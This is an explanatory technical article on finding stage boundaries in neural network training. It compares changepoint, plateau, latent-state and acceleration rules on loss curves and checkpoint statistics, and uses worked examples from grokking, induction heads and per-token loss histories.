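# Detecting Stage Boundaries in Neural Network Training from Loss Curves and Checkpoint Statistics

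## Stages, boundaries and the records a training run leaves

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Improvement rarely comes at an even pace. A small language model learns common word pairs long before it can copy a phrase from earlier in the same text, and a network learning arithmetic may reproduce its training examples for thousands of steps before it gets an unseen sum right. Researchers therefore speak of stages of training, and some have built methods that try to find where one stage ends and the next begins, using only the loss curve or statistics of saved copies of the network. Such a method is called a skill-agnostic detector because it needs no information about the skill being learned. The alternative is a probe, a test built in advance for one named skill or internal structure.

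### What a run records

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and its loss on that token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The familiar loss curve plots the average of this quantity over many tokens. At each training step the optimiser takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way against it:

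$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move at each step, and most recipes change it during training. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two image classifiers for 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold after 80 epochs and again after 120. They also applied weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

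A network's training trajectory is the sequence of parameter settings it passes through, and no one saves all of it. The loss at one step is a single number, so a run can log it at every step with almost no overhead. A checkpoint is a full copy of the weights, which takes 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. A run therefore usually leaves a dense record of a few scalars and a sparse record of checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues note that the checkpoints saved in their own experiments are only a sample of the trajectory.

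*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a way around the gap for small networks. Each run logs its training loss, training and test accuracy, weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and a fingerprint of the model state every 100 steps. The experimenters use a fixed rule to choose interesting steps from this log, then train the network again from the same random seed and save the full state only at those steps, checking the fingerprint each time. This lets anyone who can train twice choose where to put checkpoints after seeing the log. Large runs usually save checkpoints on a schedule instead, and their logs can be harder to interpret because of restarts. The training system that *K2-V2* (2025) describes for a large open language model inspects the recent loss at every iteration. When it detects a severe and lasting spike,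 it returns to the last stable checkpoint and relaunches the job, so the raw log may contain steps that the final model never went through.

### Grokking and induction heads

Two examples of abrupt learning recur throughout the literature on stages. The first is grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. The standard case is modular addition. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to compute $(x + y) \bmod 113$, using 40 random seeds. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so the network can memorise those in its training set, and at first it does. The training loss falls almost to zero while the loss on held-out sums rises. Much later the held-out loss drops sharply, at a time that differs between seeds by thousands of epochs.

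*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the delay to weight decay, which keeps the network drifting among the many parameter settings that fit the training sums equally well, away from a lookup table and towards a compact rule that reuses the same features for every sum. In modular addition, this rule represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Zhao notes that grokking has no single universal cause, and that in other experiments the amount of training data may matter more than weight decay. For detecting boundaries, the choice of record matters at least as much as the mechanism, because the training loss shows the memorising but may show almost nothing of the later shift to the compact rule.

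The other example is a sequence of stages in language models. A model first learns bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow the current one. Next it learns common n-grams, stock phrases of three or four tokens, which require it to use the order of the preceding words. Then it forms induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets the model look back at earlier positions and carry information forward from them. An induction head uses this ability to continue a pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. One head, the previous-token head, marks each position with the token before it, so C's position is marked "after B". The induction head, at the second B, looks for a position with that mark, finds C and copies it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found this order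 in a two-layer model of about three million parameters, which learned bigrams in the first 900 steps and formed induction heads after step 8,500.

Induction heads are the closest the field has to a well-attested natural transition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, the heads formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The models' use of context improved sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. Olsson's group also altered the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. These results are evidence about cause, which timing alone cannot provide.

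### Three rules for a boundary

A stage is a stretch of training in which a chosen statistic changes in one consistent way. A stage boundary is the step, or the interval between checkpoints, at which one stage gives way to the next under a stated rule. This definition is deliberately relative to the statistic and the rule, so changing either may move the boundary. If the statistic is available only at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, no rule can reliably locate the boundary more precisely than that interval.

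A changepoint is a time at which the statistical model that best describes a series changes. In the simplest version the model is a constant level with noise. One cuts the series $y_1, \dots, y_T$ into segments, adds up the squared deviations of each point from the mean of its own segment, and charges a penalty for every cut:

$$\min_{K,\ \tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K} \ \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ \sum_{t=\tau_k+1}^{\tau_{k+1}} (y_t - \bar{y}_k)^2 \; + \; \text{penalty}(K).$$

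Here $\tau_0 = 0$, $\tau_{K+1} = T$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the mean of segment $k$. Without the penalty, the best solution would put every point in its own segment. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to a series of language model checkpoints, where $y_t$ is the gap between the model's log perplexity (its average loss) on bad sentences and on good ones.

A plateau rule places a stage boundary at the pause between two periods of change. Hoogland and colleagues apply one to a curve of the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters. They smooth the curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and put a boundary wherever the slope is zero. Real curves often slow down without stopping, so they also accept a point where the curve is at its flattest and its slope is below a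 set tolerance. They list the choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure time in steps or in their logarithm, and the tolerance. A person has to make these choices, but the procedure needs no further human judgement.

The third kind of rule assigns each checkpoint a latent state, an unobserved discrete label, and puts a boundary wherever the label changes. Hu and colleagues obtain the labels from a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a system moves between a few hidden states and that each state produces measurements with its own typical values. Their measurements are 14 summary statistics of the weights. Unlike a changepoint rule, which treats every segment as new, this rule can give a later segment the same label as an earlier one.

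### The same curve under each rule

An invented loss curve has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from 0 to 12,000. The loss falls from 10 to 6 over the first 4,000 steps, one unit per checkpoint. It then barely falls over the next four checkpoints, to 5.8, 5.7, 5.6 and 5.4. From step 8,000 it again falls by one unit per checkpoint, down to 1.4. Most people would describe this noiseless curve as a fall, a pause and a second fall.

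| Rule | What it reads | Boundaries (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Changepoint, constant level per segment, penalty of 5 per cut | the loss | 3,000 and 10,000 |
| Plateau, flattest point with slope below 0.2 per 1,000 steps | the slope of the loss | 6,000 |
| Latent state, one state for large drops and one for small | the drop since the last checkpoint | 5,000 and 9,000 |

The changepoint rule places boundaries in the middle of the falls, because a constant level fits a slope badly and the best way to improve the fit is to split the slope in two. The plateau rule marks the middle of the pause, so it finds one boundary where the others find two. The latent-state rule marks the first checkpoint after each bend and gives the second fall the same label as the first.

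None of these answers is wrong, and small changes in settings move them. If the penalty drops from 5 to 1, the changepoint rule returns four boundaries, at steps 2,000, 4,000, 9,000 and 11,000. With a tolerance of 0.05, the plateau rule finds no boundary. If the latent-state model takes the loss itself as input, with three states at the levels of the three segments, its boundaries move to steps 3,000 and 10,000, matching those of the changepoint rule at a penalty of 5. The methods therefore disagree partly because they use different inputs and partly because they make different assumptions about what a stage is. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) dates the start of a breakthrough by the point of greatest acceleration, which on this curve is step 8,000 if acceleration means the speeding-up of improvement. A reported boundary "at step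 6,000" means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

### Steep curves and phase transitions

All three rules will also divide a curve that has no sudden changes. Hu and colleagues trained 40 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures, and found that learning was smooth and hardly sensitive to the random seed. Their hidden Markov model still split the runs into a chain of states, which every run visited in the same order. The boundaries between these states are valid under the rule, but they summarise a gradual drift in the weights rather than mark the appearance of something new.

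An abrupt jump on a plot can be an artifact of the metric. Accuracy counts an answer as right only when the correct option outscores every other. In an example of Zhao's, the probability of the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stays at zero, and accuracy then jumps when the probability rises a little further. Kangaslahti and colleagues stress that a smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. If a model learns many skills, each with a sudden drop in loss at different times and for different examples, the average loss declines gently.

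Papers on these subjects often call a steep change a "phase transition". Hu and colleagues use the term for a period containing an inflection in the loss that then lasts, with no return to chance performance, and by that standard a single run is enough to exhibit one. In physics the term is much more demanding. Let $A_s(\lambda)$ be some measured property of a system of size $s$ as a control setting $\lambda$ varies, for example

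$$A_s(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\lambda - \lambda_c)}}.$$

For every finite $s$ this is a smooth curve. Its rise from 10 to 90 per cent has a width of about $4.4/s$, which shrinks as the system grows, and in the limit of infinite size the curve is a step at $\lambda_c$. A phase transition is this sharpening in the limit, whereas a smooth crossover keeps a finite width however large the system becomes. One curve from one system, however steep, is therefore not enough to distinguish them.

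The stricter claim about a neural network therefore requires a measure of size and an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other. Zhao adds that the order parameter should preferably not be the score one is trying to explain. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for modular addition by increasing the modulus, but it looks for a sharp boundary as the share of sums used for training changes, not as training proceeds. A stage boundary does not imply the stricter claim. The change at the boundary might become sharper with size or stay gradual at any size, and the detectors cannot tell which from a single run.

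### What counts as the right answer

The usual way to find a transition is to define a skill in advance, measure it at each checkpoint and look for a sudden change. Kangaslahti and colleagues call this the top-down approach and contrast it with a bottom-up search, in which one starts from the training behaviour and afterwards identifies what the model learned. Hoogland and colleagues make a similar case for their degeneracy measure, which can reveal a change that does not show in the loss and does not require anyone to understand the mechanism first. These methods are useful because people can write probes only for things they already know to look for, such as induction heads. However, the detector returns only a step number, and somebody still has to interpret it.

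A detection rule returns a step number that is hard to mark as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues sort the evidence that training has two phases into four families, based on gradients, the curvature of the loss, the path through parameter space and what the network can do, and these four need not change at the same time. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have generally detected transitions in finished runs and then matched them to events they already knew about. This can confirm a boundary when a matching event turns up, but it is much less help when none does. Hoogland and colleagues divided their language model's training into five stages and found no significant change in structure or behaviour in the last one. That stage may be an artefact of the rule, or the model may have learned something they had no test for, and matching boundaries to known events cannot settle which.

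## Changepoint analysis of the loss curve

Changepoint analysis divides a series of measurements into segments. Statisticians first used it in factory inspection and later in genetics and finance. Their software can also process a loss curve, but a loss curve violates several of the assumptions behind these methods, most seriously the assumption that the series keeps a constant level between changes.

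### The cost of a segment and the price of a cut

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give the general form of the penalised cost in the previous section. For a series $y_1, \dots, y_n$, one chooses the number $m$ of changepoints and their positions $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_m$ together to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \mathcal{C}\big(y_{(\tau_{i-1}+1):\tau_i}\big) + \beta m, \qquad \tau_0 = 0,\ \tau_{m+1} = n.$$

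The function $\mathcal{C}$ measures how badly a simple model fits one segment, and $\beta$ is the penalty per changepoint. Squared deviations from the segment's mean are one choice of $\mathcal{C}$, and other choices detect other kinds of change. Killick and colleagues use one that detects changes in variance and another that fits an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the few before it.

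Two short series, with squared error and a penalty of 2, show what the constant-level cost does.

| Series | Values | Cost, no change | Cost, one change after the third value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 6.04 | 0.04 | 6.00 |
| Ramp | 5.0, 4.6, 4.2, 3.8, 3.4, 3.0 | 2.80 | 0.64 | 2.16 |

Both series have a mean of 4.0. In the step series, the two halves have means of 5.0 and 3.0 and hardly any scatter, so one cut removes nearly all the squared error. The ramp falls by 0.4 from each point to the next, so its slope never changes. Cutting it in half still reduces the squared error by 2.16, which is more than the penalty, so the detector reports a changepoint in a straight line. A second cut would reduce the error by only 0.24, which is less than the penalty.

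The ramp result gets worse with more data. For a line that falls by $s$ per point, a cut in the middle of $n$ points reduces the summed squared error by $s^2 n^3/16$. If someone logs the same fall from 5.0 to 3.0 at 60 points instead of six, the reduction from one cut rises to 15.5, and the best segmentation at a penalty of 2 has two changepoints.

### Searching for the best segmentation

A series of $n$ points has $2^{n-1}$ possible segmentations, so nobody tries them all. The exact methods build the answer from left to right. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest penalised cost for the first $s$ values, with $F(0) = -\beta$. The last changepoint before $s$ must be at some earlier position $t$, so

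$$F(s) = \min_{t < s}\ \big[F(t) + \mathcal{C}(y_{(t+1):s}) + \beta\big].$$

Killick and colleagues added the PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) algorithm to this recursion. PELT permanently drops a position $t$ as soon as $F(t) + \mathcal{C}(y_{(t+1):s}) \ge F(s)$, because $s$ will then be at least as good a place for the last changepoint whatever comes later. This condition applies to squared error; some costs need an added constant. On the step series, PELT has dropped positions 0, 1 and 2 by the time it has processed the fifth value, so for the sixth it compares three positions instead of six. It returns the exact minimum, 2.04.

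PELT's running time is proportional to $n$ only under certain conditions, chiefly that the number of changepoints grows in proportion to $n$. Killick and colleagues warn that this need not hold when someone samples a fixed period more finely, as logging a training run at every step does. In the worst case, pruning removes no candidate changepoints and the running time grows with $n^2$. An easy remedy is to average the loss over blocks of, say, 100 steps before the search.

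Binary segmentation is older and usually faster. It finds the best single cut, keeps it if it improves the fit by more than the penalty, and then repeats the test inside each piece. This can miss changes that improve the fit enough only when added in pairs. For example, suppose the loss spikes and then subsides, with values 3, 3, 5, 5, 3, 3. The best single cut reduces the squared error by only 1.33, so at a penalty of 2 binary segmentation finds no changes. Two cuts together reduce it by 5.33, which exceeds their combined penalty of 4, so PELT finds both. The difference can be large on real data. Killick and colleagues split several years of hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic into calm and stormy periods, and PELT found 17 changepoints where binary segmentation found six.

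CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, works while the data arrive. To watch for a fall below a reference level $\mu_0$, one updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \mu_0 - y_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ stops small wobbles from accumulating. The method assumes that the level before the change is known and constant, and the threshold does the work of the penalty. With $\mu_0 = 5$, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 2$, the alarm comes at the fifth value in the step series, where $S$ reaches 2.9. It comes at the fifth value in the ramp too, where $S$ reaches 2.1.

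*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that gives a probability for each possible run length, the time since the last changepoint, instead of an alarm. When a new value arrives, the algorithm computes how probable that value was under each run length, using only the data in that run. It multiplies each result by $1 - H$ for the case in which the run continues and by $H$ for the case in which a new run starts, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. The hazard $H$ is the prior probability of a change at each step. Adams and MacKay set it to 1/250 for 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, and the inferred changepoints matched the abrupt jumps in the data.

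Their model assumes that the values within a run, meaning the stretch between two changepoints, are independent draws from one distribution. When the loss falls steadily, each new value is lower than expected from a long run, so probability keeps shifting towards short runs even though nothing abrupt has happened.

### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty depends on the units of the series. The usual choices, Akaike's criterion (AIC, $\beta = 2p$) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, $\beta = p \ln n$), apply when the cost is twice the negative log-likelihood. Here $p$ is the number of parameters that each changepoint adds, which is two for a constant level (the new level and the position). For Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, the equivalent BIC penalty on plain squared error is $\sigma^2 p \ln n$.

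In the step series, the scatter within each half implies a variance of about 0.01, which gives a penalty of 0.036. The step is still by far the largest change and produces exactly one cut. But if the ramp had the same amount of noise, the same penalty would split it into six segments of one value each. A penalty derived from the noise is therefore appropriate only if the segment model fits the data.

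A common alternative is to try many penalties and see which boundaries survive. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies groups of interacting models rather than training, first subtracts a fitted straight line from each series. It then runs PELT across a range of penalties, picks one with a score modelled on BIC, and treats the boundaries that remain at the largest penalty as the strongest candidates. A boundary that survives high penalties marks a large shift, but not necessarily a sudden one. For example, the false boundary in the 60-point ramp survives any penalty up to 15.5. Subtracting a line would remove that boundary, but it would not remove the curvature of a loss curve.

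Fixing the number of changepoints in advance removes even this protection. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran several search methods on the monthly mix of topics in online discussions about education. Binary segmentation and an exact search returned however many boundaries were requested, from one to five, and agreed on the dates each time. PELT found none at any penalty between 5 and 50, which the paper takes as confirmation that the mix drifted gradually.

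That inference is weak if the topic shares went into the squared-error cost unscaled. Splitting $n$ points into equal halves whose levels differ by $d$ reduces the cost by $nd^2/4$. An abrupt shift of ten percentage points from one topic to another gives $d^2 = 0.02$, so it would take about 1,000 months of data to offset a penalty of 5. Failing to detect a changepoint is informative only if the penalty was low enough to allow detection.

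### Smooth loss curves and false boundaries

Loss curves look much more like the ramp than the step. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, follows a power law in the number of steps once an early transient is over. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives a power law with exponent 1/3 in a toy model, and traces it to the functions that turn a network's scores into probabilities and then into a loss. A curve such as

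$$L(t) = 2 + 8\,t^{-1/3}$$

therefore makes a reasonable example. It falls from 10 at the first step to 2.8 at step 1,000 and 2.4 at step 8,000, with no transition anywhere.

It is possible to work out roughly what a constant-level detector does to this curve. Over a short stretch the curve is nearly straight with some slope $s$, and a segment of $\ell$ steps costs about $s^2\ell^3/12$, plus the penalty. The segment length that gives the lowest cost per step is

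$$\ell = \left(\frac{6\beta}{s^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose the loss at each step has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the log covers 20,000 steps. The BIC penalty is then about 0.2. The detector places roughly fourteen boundaries between steps 1,000 and 20,000, with segments about 260 steps long near step 1,000 and about 1,600 near step 8,000. Segment length grows almost in proportion to $t$, so on a logarithmic axis the segments look like a series of evenly spaced stages.

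The obvious repair is to let each segment have a slope. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) does this for experiments in which a system chooses which examples people should label. It fits

$$Z(t) = b_0 + b_1 t + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \gamma_j \max(0,\ t - \tau_j) + \text{noise},$$

in which each breakpoint $\tau_j$ changes the slope by $\gamma_j$ and the line stays unbroken, and it chooses the number of breakpoints by BIC.

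A fit of this kind can date a transition consistently. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted connected straight lines to an induction-head score across 30 checkpoints per model, and took the first bend as the moment the heads emerge. With batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the number of updates before that moment was close to $e^{13.26} B^{-0.37} C^{-0.62}$, regardless of model size. Repeating six of the configurations with two more random seeds gave similar dates. Their probe score stays near its minimum and then rises, which makes the transition much easier to date than one in a loss curve that bends throughout training.

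Fitting a sloping line to each segment also changes which penalty is sensible. The ramp then fits perfectly with no changepoints. On the step series, a single line has a fitting error of 1.20 and two separate lines have an error of 0.03. Adding the changepoint reduces the error by only 1.17, so the detector now misses a real step at a penalty of 2. With a noise variance of 0.01 and three extra parameters per change, BIC gives a penalty of about 0.05, and the detector finds the step again.

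Replotting the curve on logarithmic axes does not remove the problem. A pure power law is a straight line on those axes, but the example curve levels off at 2, so its slope is −0.27 at the first step, −0.10 at step 1,000 and −0.01 at step one million, and a piecewise-linear fit will have breakpoints. Real curves may need a richer formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute with two power-law terms and a floor, $a + bC^{-c} + eC^{-f}$, where $C$ here is the compute spent. The slope of this function also changes smoothly.

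The BIC formula above assumes independent errors, but training logs often show a running average, which correlates neighbouring errors. If each error retains 90 per cent of the previous one, the variance of a long segment's mean is about 19 times what it would be with independent errors, and the penalty has to rise by a similar factor. The noise may also shrink as training proceeds. A single noise estimate for the whole run is then too small at the start, where it produces false boundaries, and too large at the end, where it hides real ones. Fitting a separate variance to each segment addresses this, but the method then also detects changes in the noise alone.

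If the checkpoints are dense enough, measuring the loss on the same held-out text at each one removes the variation between batches. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides a checkpoint for every 100 training steps of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, which would allow this.

The most useful safeguard against false boundaries is a smooth null, a set of artificial loss curves with no stage boundaries. To make them, one fits a smooth formula to the whole real curve and adds noise of the same size and correlation as the real noise. Any boundary the detector finds in these curves, with its settings unchanged, is a false alarm. If it finds about as many in them as in the real curve, it is responding only to the general shape of the loss.

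### The acceleration rule

A simpler method skips the segments and looks for the sharpest bend. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break in a metric $f$ as

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \ \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

This is the point where the change over the next $\Delta$ steps most exceeds the change over the last $\Delta$ steps. It maximizes a second difference, so it approximates the point of greatest acceleration. When no checkpoint exists at the required distance, Chen and colleagues estimate the value from the surrounding checkpoints.

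The formula suits a score that rises, such as accuracy. If the loss is used unchanged, the formula finds where a fall ends. On the invented curve from the previous section, it returns step 4,000, where the pause begins. Finding the start of the second fall requires negating the loss first.

The rule also returns an answer for every curve, since every list of numbers has a largest entry. On the smooth example $2 + 8t^{-1/3}$, it picks the earliest step allowed, or the latest if one changes the sign. A break at either end of the record is therefore suspect. A maximum below zero after the sign change is also suspect, because it means that improvement never sped up.

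If each value has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the second difference has a standard deviation of about $2.4\sigma$ for any window width $\Delta$. A bend in the curve contributes an amount proportional to $\Delta$, so a wider window makes the bend easier to detect but harder to separate from a second bend nearby.

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Its loss dropped steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every random seed. Within that drop, they used the rule to find two breaks in other metrics, first in how well the model's attention heads picked out the grammatical neighbours of each word, and later in its accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both breaks remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and when they plotted progress against the size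 of the weights instead of the step number. The drop in the loss marked a real transition, but the loss curve alone would not have shown that there were two.

*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) shows that the second difference of the loss mainly reflects changes in per-step progress, not the curvature of the loss landscape. Under plain gradient descent, the loss on one example changes at each step by about $-\eta\,\langle g_i, g\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_i$ is that example's gradient and $g$ is the gradient of the whole loss. The change in this quantity between steps scales with $\eta$, while curvature enters the second difference only at order $\eta^2$. A small second difference therefore means that progress is steady, but the gradient may still be large.

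### Boundaries reported in training runs

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 run a changepoint algorithm on the training loss itself. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* uses grammar scores, and Kangaslahti and colleagues use the losses of single examples. The best-documented use of PELT on checkpoints also analyzes a quantity other than the training loss.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from each layer of a language model, fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across the layers, and used the steepness of that curve as the index. Rahbar computed it at 19 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, for two models in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. PELT found a changepoint at step 256 for the 410-million-parameter model, with a mean index of 39.57 before it and 66.02 after, but found none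 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Rahbar suspects that some of the extreme values are artefacts of the curve fitting, including a peak near 300 at step 1,000 in the smaller model. The changepoint depends heavily on that peak. Ten checkpoints come after the boundary, and the nine other than the peak average about 40, the same as before the change. From step 4,000 the index is mostly between 10 and 30, below its starting level, so the series shows no lasting rise.

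The absence of a changepoint in the larger model is just as hard to interpret. Its index ranged between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and fell to near zero from step 4,000 onwards. Splitting the series at this fall would reduce squared error far more than splitting the smaller model's series at step 256, so no single penalty could accept the split in the smaller model and reject the one in the larger model. The analysis must have used another cost function or a separate penalty for each series, but the paper specifies only a minimum segment length of three checkpoints. The changepoint at step 256 is weak evidence of a stage boundary, and the single-author study has not been independently replicated.

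*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), which studies networks that learn from unlabelled data, is the closest recent test on the loss itself. In some runs, readability, a measure of the quality of the network's internal representations, declined partway through training. The experimenters ran CUSUM and two related alarm methods on the loss and several other label-free signals, with thresholds set on separate control runs. Even the best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also raised alarms in some runs with no decline. In the runs where readability fell, the loss kept improving, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss always came at or after the onset.

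## Loss curves of single tokens and examples

Changepoint methods start from one averaged curve, and the averaging can hide a transition completely. Suppose a test set has ten tokens, and a model learns the first around step 1,000, the second around step 2,000, and so on up to step 10,000. The loss on token $k$ follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

$$\ell_k(t) = \frac{4}{1 + e^{(t - 1000k)/500}}$$

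Each curve starts near 4, ends near 0 and makes 80 per cent of its fall within about 2,200 steps.

| Step | Loss on token 5 | Loss on token 7 | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.93 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 4,000 | 3.52 | 3.99 | 2.60 |
| 5,000 | 2.00 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| 6,000 | 0.48 | 3.52 | 1.80 |
| 7,000 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The average loss falls by 0.40 every 1,000 steps, and its slope varies by less than 1 per cent over this range. Ten tokens that each improved at a steady rate would give the same average, so the two cases cannot be told apart from the average. In a test set of 10,000 tokens, a drop of 4 on one token lowers the average by only 0.0004, so a transition shows up in the average loss curve only if many tokens drop at about the same time.

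### How far single tokens learn in steps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a task from 500 subtasks. In each one, the model must determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks in the data follow a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask, while the total loss followed a smooth power law.

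*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* reports a test of the same idea on real text. The experimenters trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints, and fitted a sigmoid to each token's history:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i (t - \tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

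Here $\tau_i$ is the token's learning time, $\lambda_i$ the sharpness of its drop, $\Delta_i$ the size of the drop and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ the level at which the loss settles. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss. Learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer learned late. Combining this distribution with a single drop shape for all tokens reproduced the rate at which the validation loss fell.

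They also ran a control in which they set the difficulty themselves. A small transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of length one to ten, with every length equally common. It learned the short expressions first, and the overall loss fell almost in a straight line, as in the table above. The distribution of learning times therefore seems to determine the shape of the aggregate curve.

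The evidence that each token improves in one abrupt step is weaker. The formula fits a single main change to every token, whether or not there is one, and the fitted curves can average to the right total even if many individual fits are poor. Aligned sigmoids also differ only in height and width, so some of the similarity between drops comes from the formula. In favour of the claim, the loss on the example tokens tracked through three independent runs dropped at similar times in each. The experimenters also released the loss histories of a million tokens, so others can check the fits.

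Michaud and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared Pythia models of different sizes rather than different points in training. On most tokens the loss improved at several sizes, and they call these tokens polygenic. Only some tokens showed one sharp drop, and they call these monogenic, like a trait that depends on one gene. They warn that a sharp drop on a single token could be noise, because they had only one run at each size.

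### Tokens that change together

When the losses of single tokens are noisy, one can look for many that change at once. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) recorded the losses on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at dozens of snapshots of each small model and fewer of the large ones. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which these lists of 10,000 losses vary most, and plotting the snapshots along the first two shows each training run as a path. In models with more than one layer, the path turned abruptly while induction heads were forming. The one-layer model, which cannot form them, showed no such turn.

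A bend on such a map does not establish a transition by itself. The ten-token example also traces an arch that turns back halfway along the second component, although the model learns at a constant rate throughout. Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence because their turn was abrupt and coincided with a jump in a separate measure of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They defined the window from that measure, so the map corroborated a transition they had found by other means. They acknowledge that the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence for their larger models, which had only about 15 snapshots.

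They also followed individual tokens in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The loss on the last token of "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage, fell sharply during the transition. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. Opposite changes like these partly cancel in the average loss.

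Tokens can also be grouped by the gradients they produce. Michaud and colleagues assumed that if a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, already predicted confidently and correctly. They computed the angle between every pair of gradients and divided the tokens into 400 groups with spectral clustering, which looks for blocks of mutually similar items. Many groups were interpretable. One contained numbers that continued various numerical sequences, so its members shared a rule and not merely an output.

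This method groups tokens but doesn't show when the model learned each group, because the gradients come from a single finished model. It also puts each token in only one group, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic because many tokens look polygenic, meaning that they depend on more than one skill. For a token that depends on two skills, it would be useful to split the token's own loss history into parts.

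### From single weights to directions

Loss change allocation, or LCA, provides a way to do the splitting. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided the change in loss at each training step among the weights:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}(\theta_t)\,\big(\theta_{t+1,j} - \theta_{t,j}\big).$$

A weight that moves by 0.01 where its gradient is −2 contributes −0.02 to the loss change. The formula is exact only for very small steps, because the gradient changes during the step. Lan and colleagues therefore also computed the gradient halfway through each step, and subdivided further until the error in the loss change was below 0.001.

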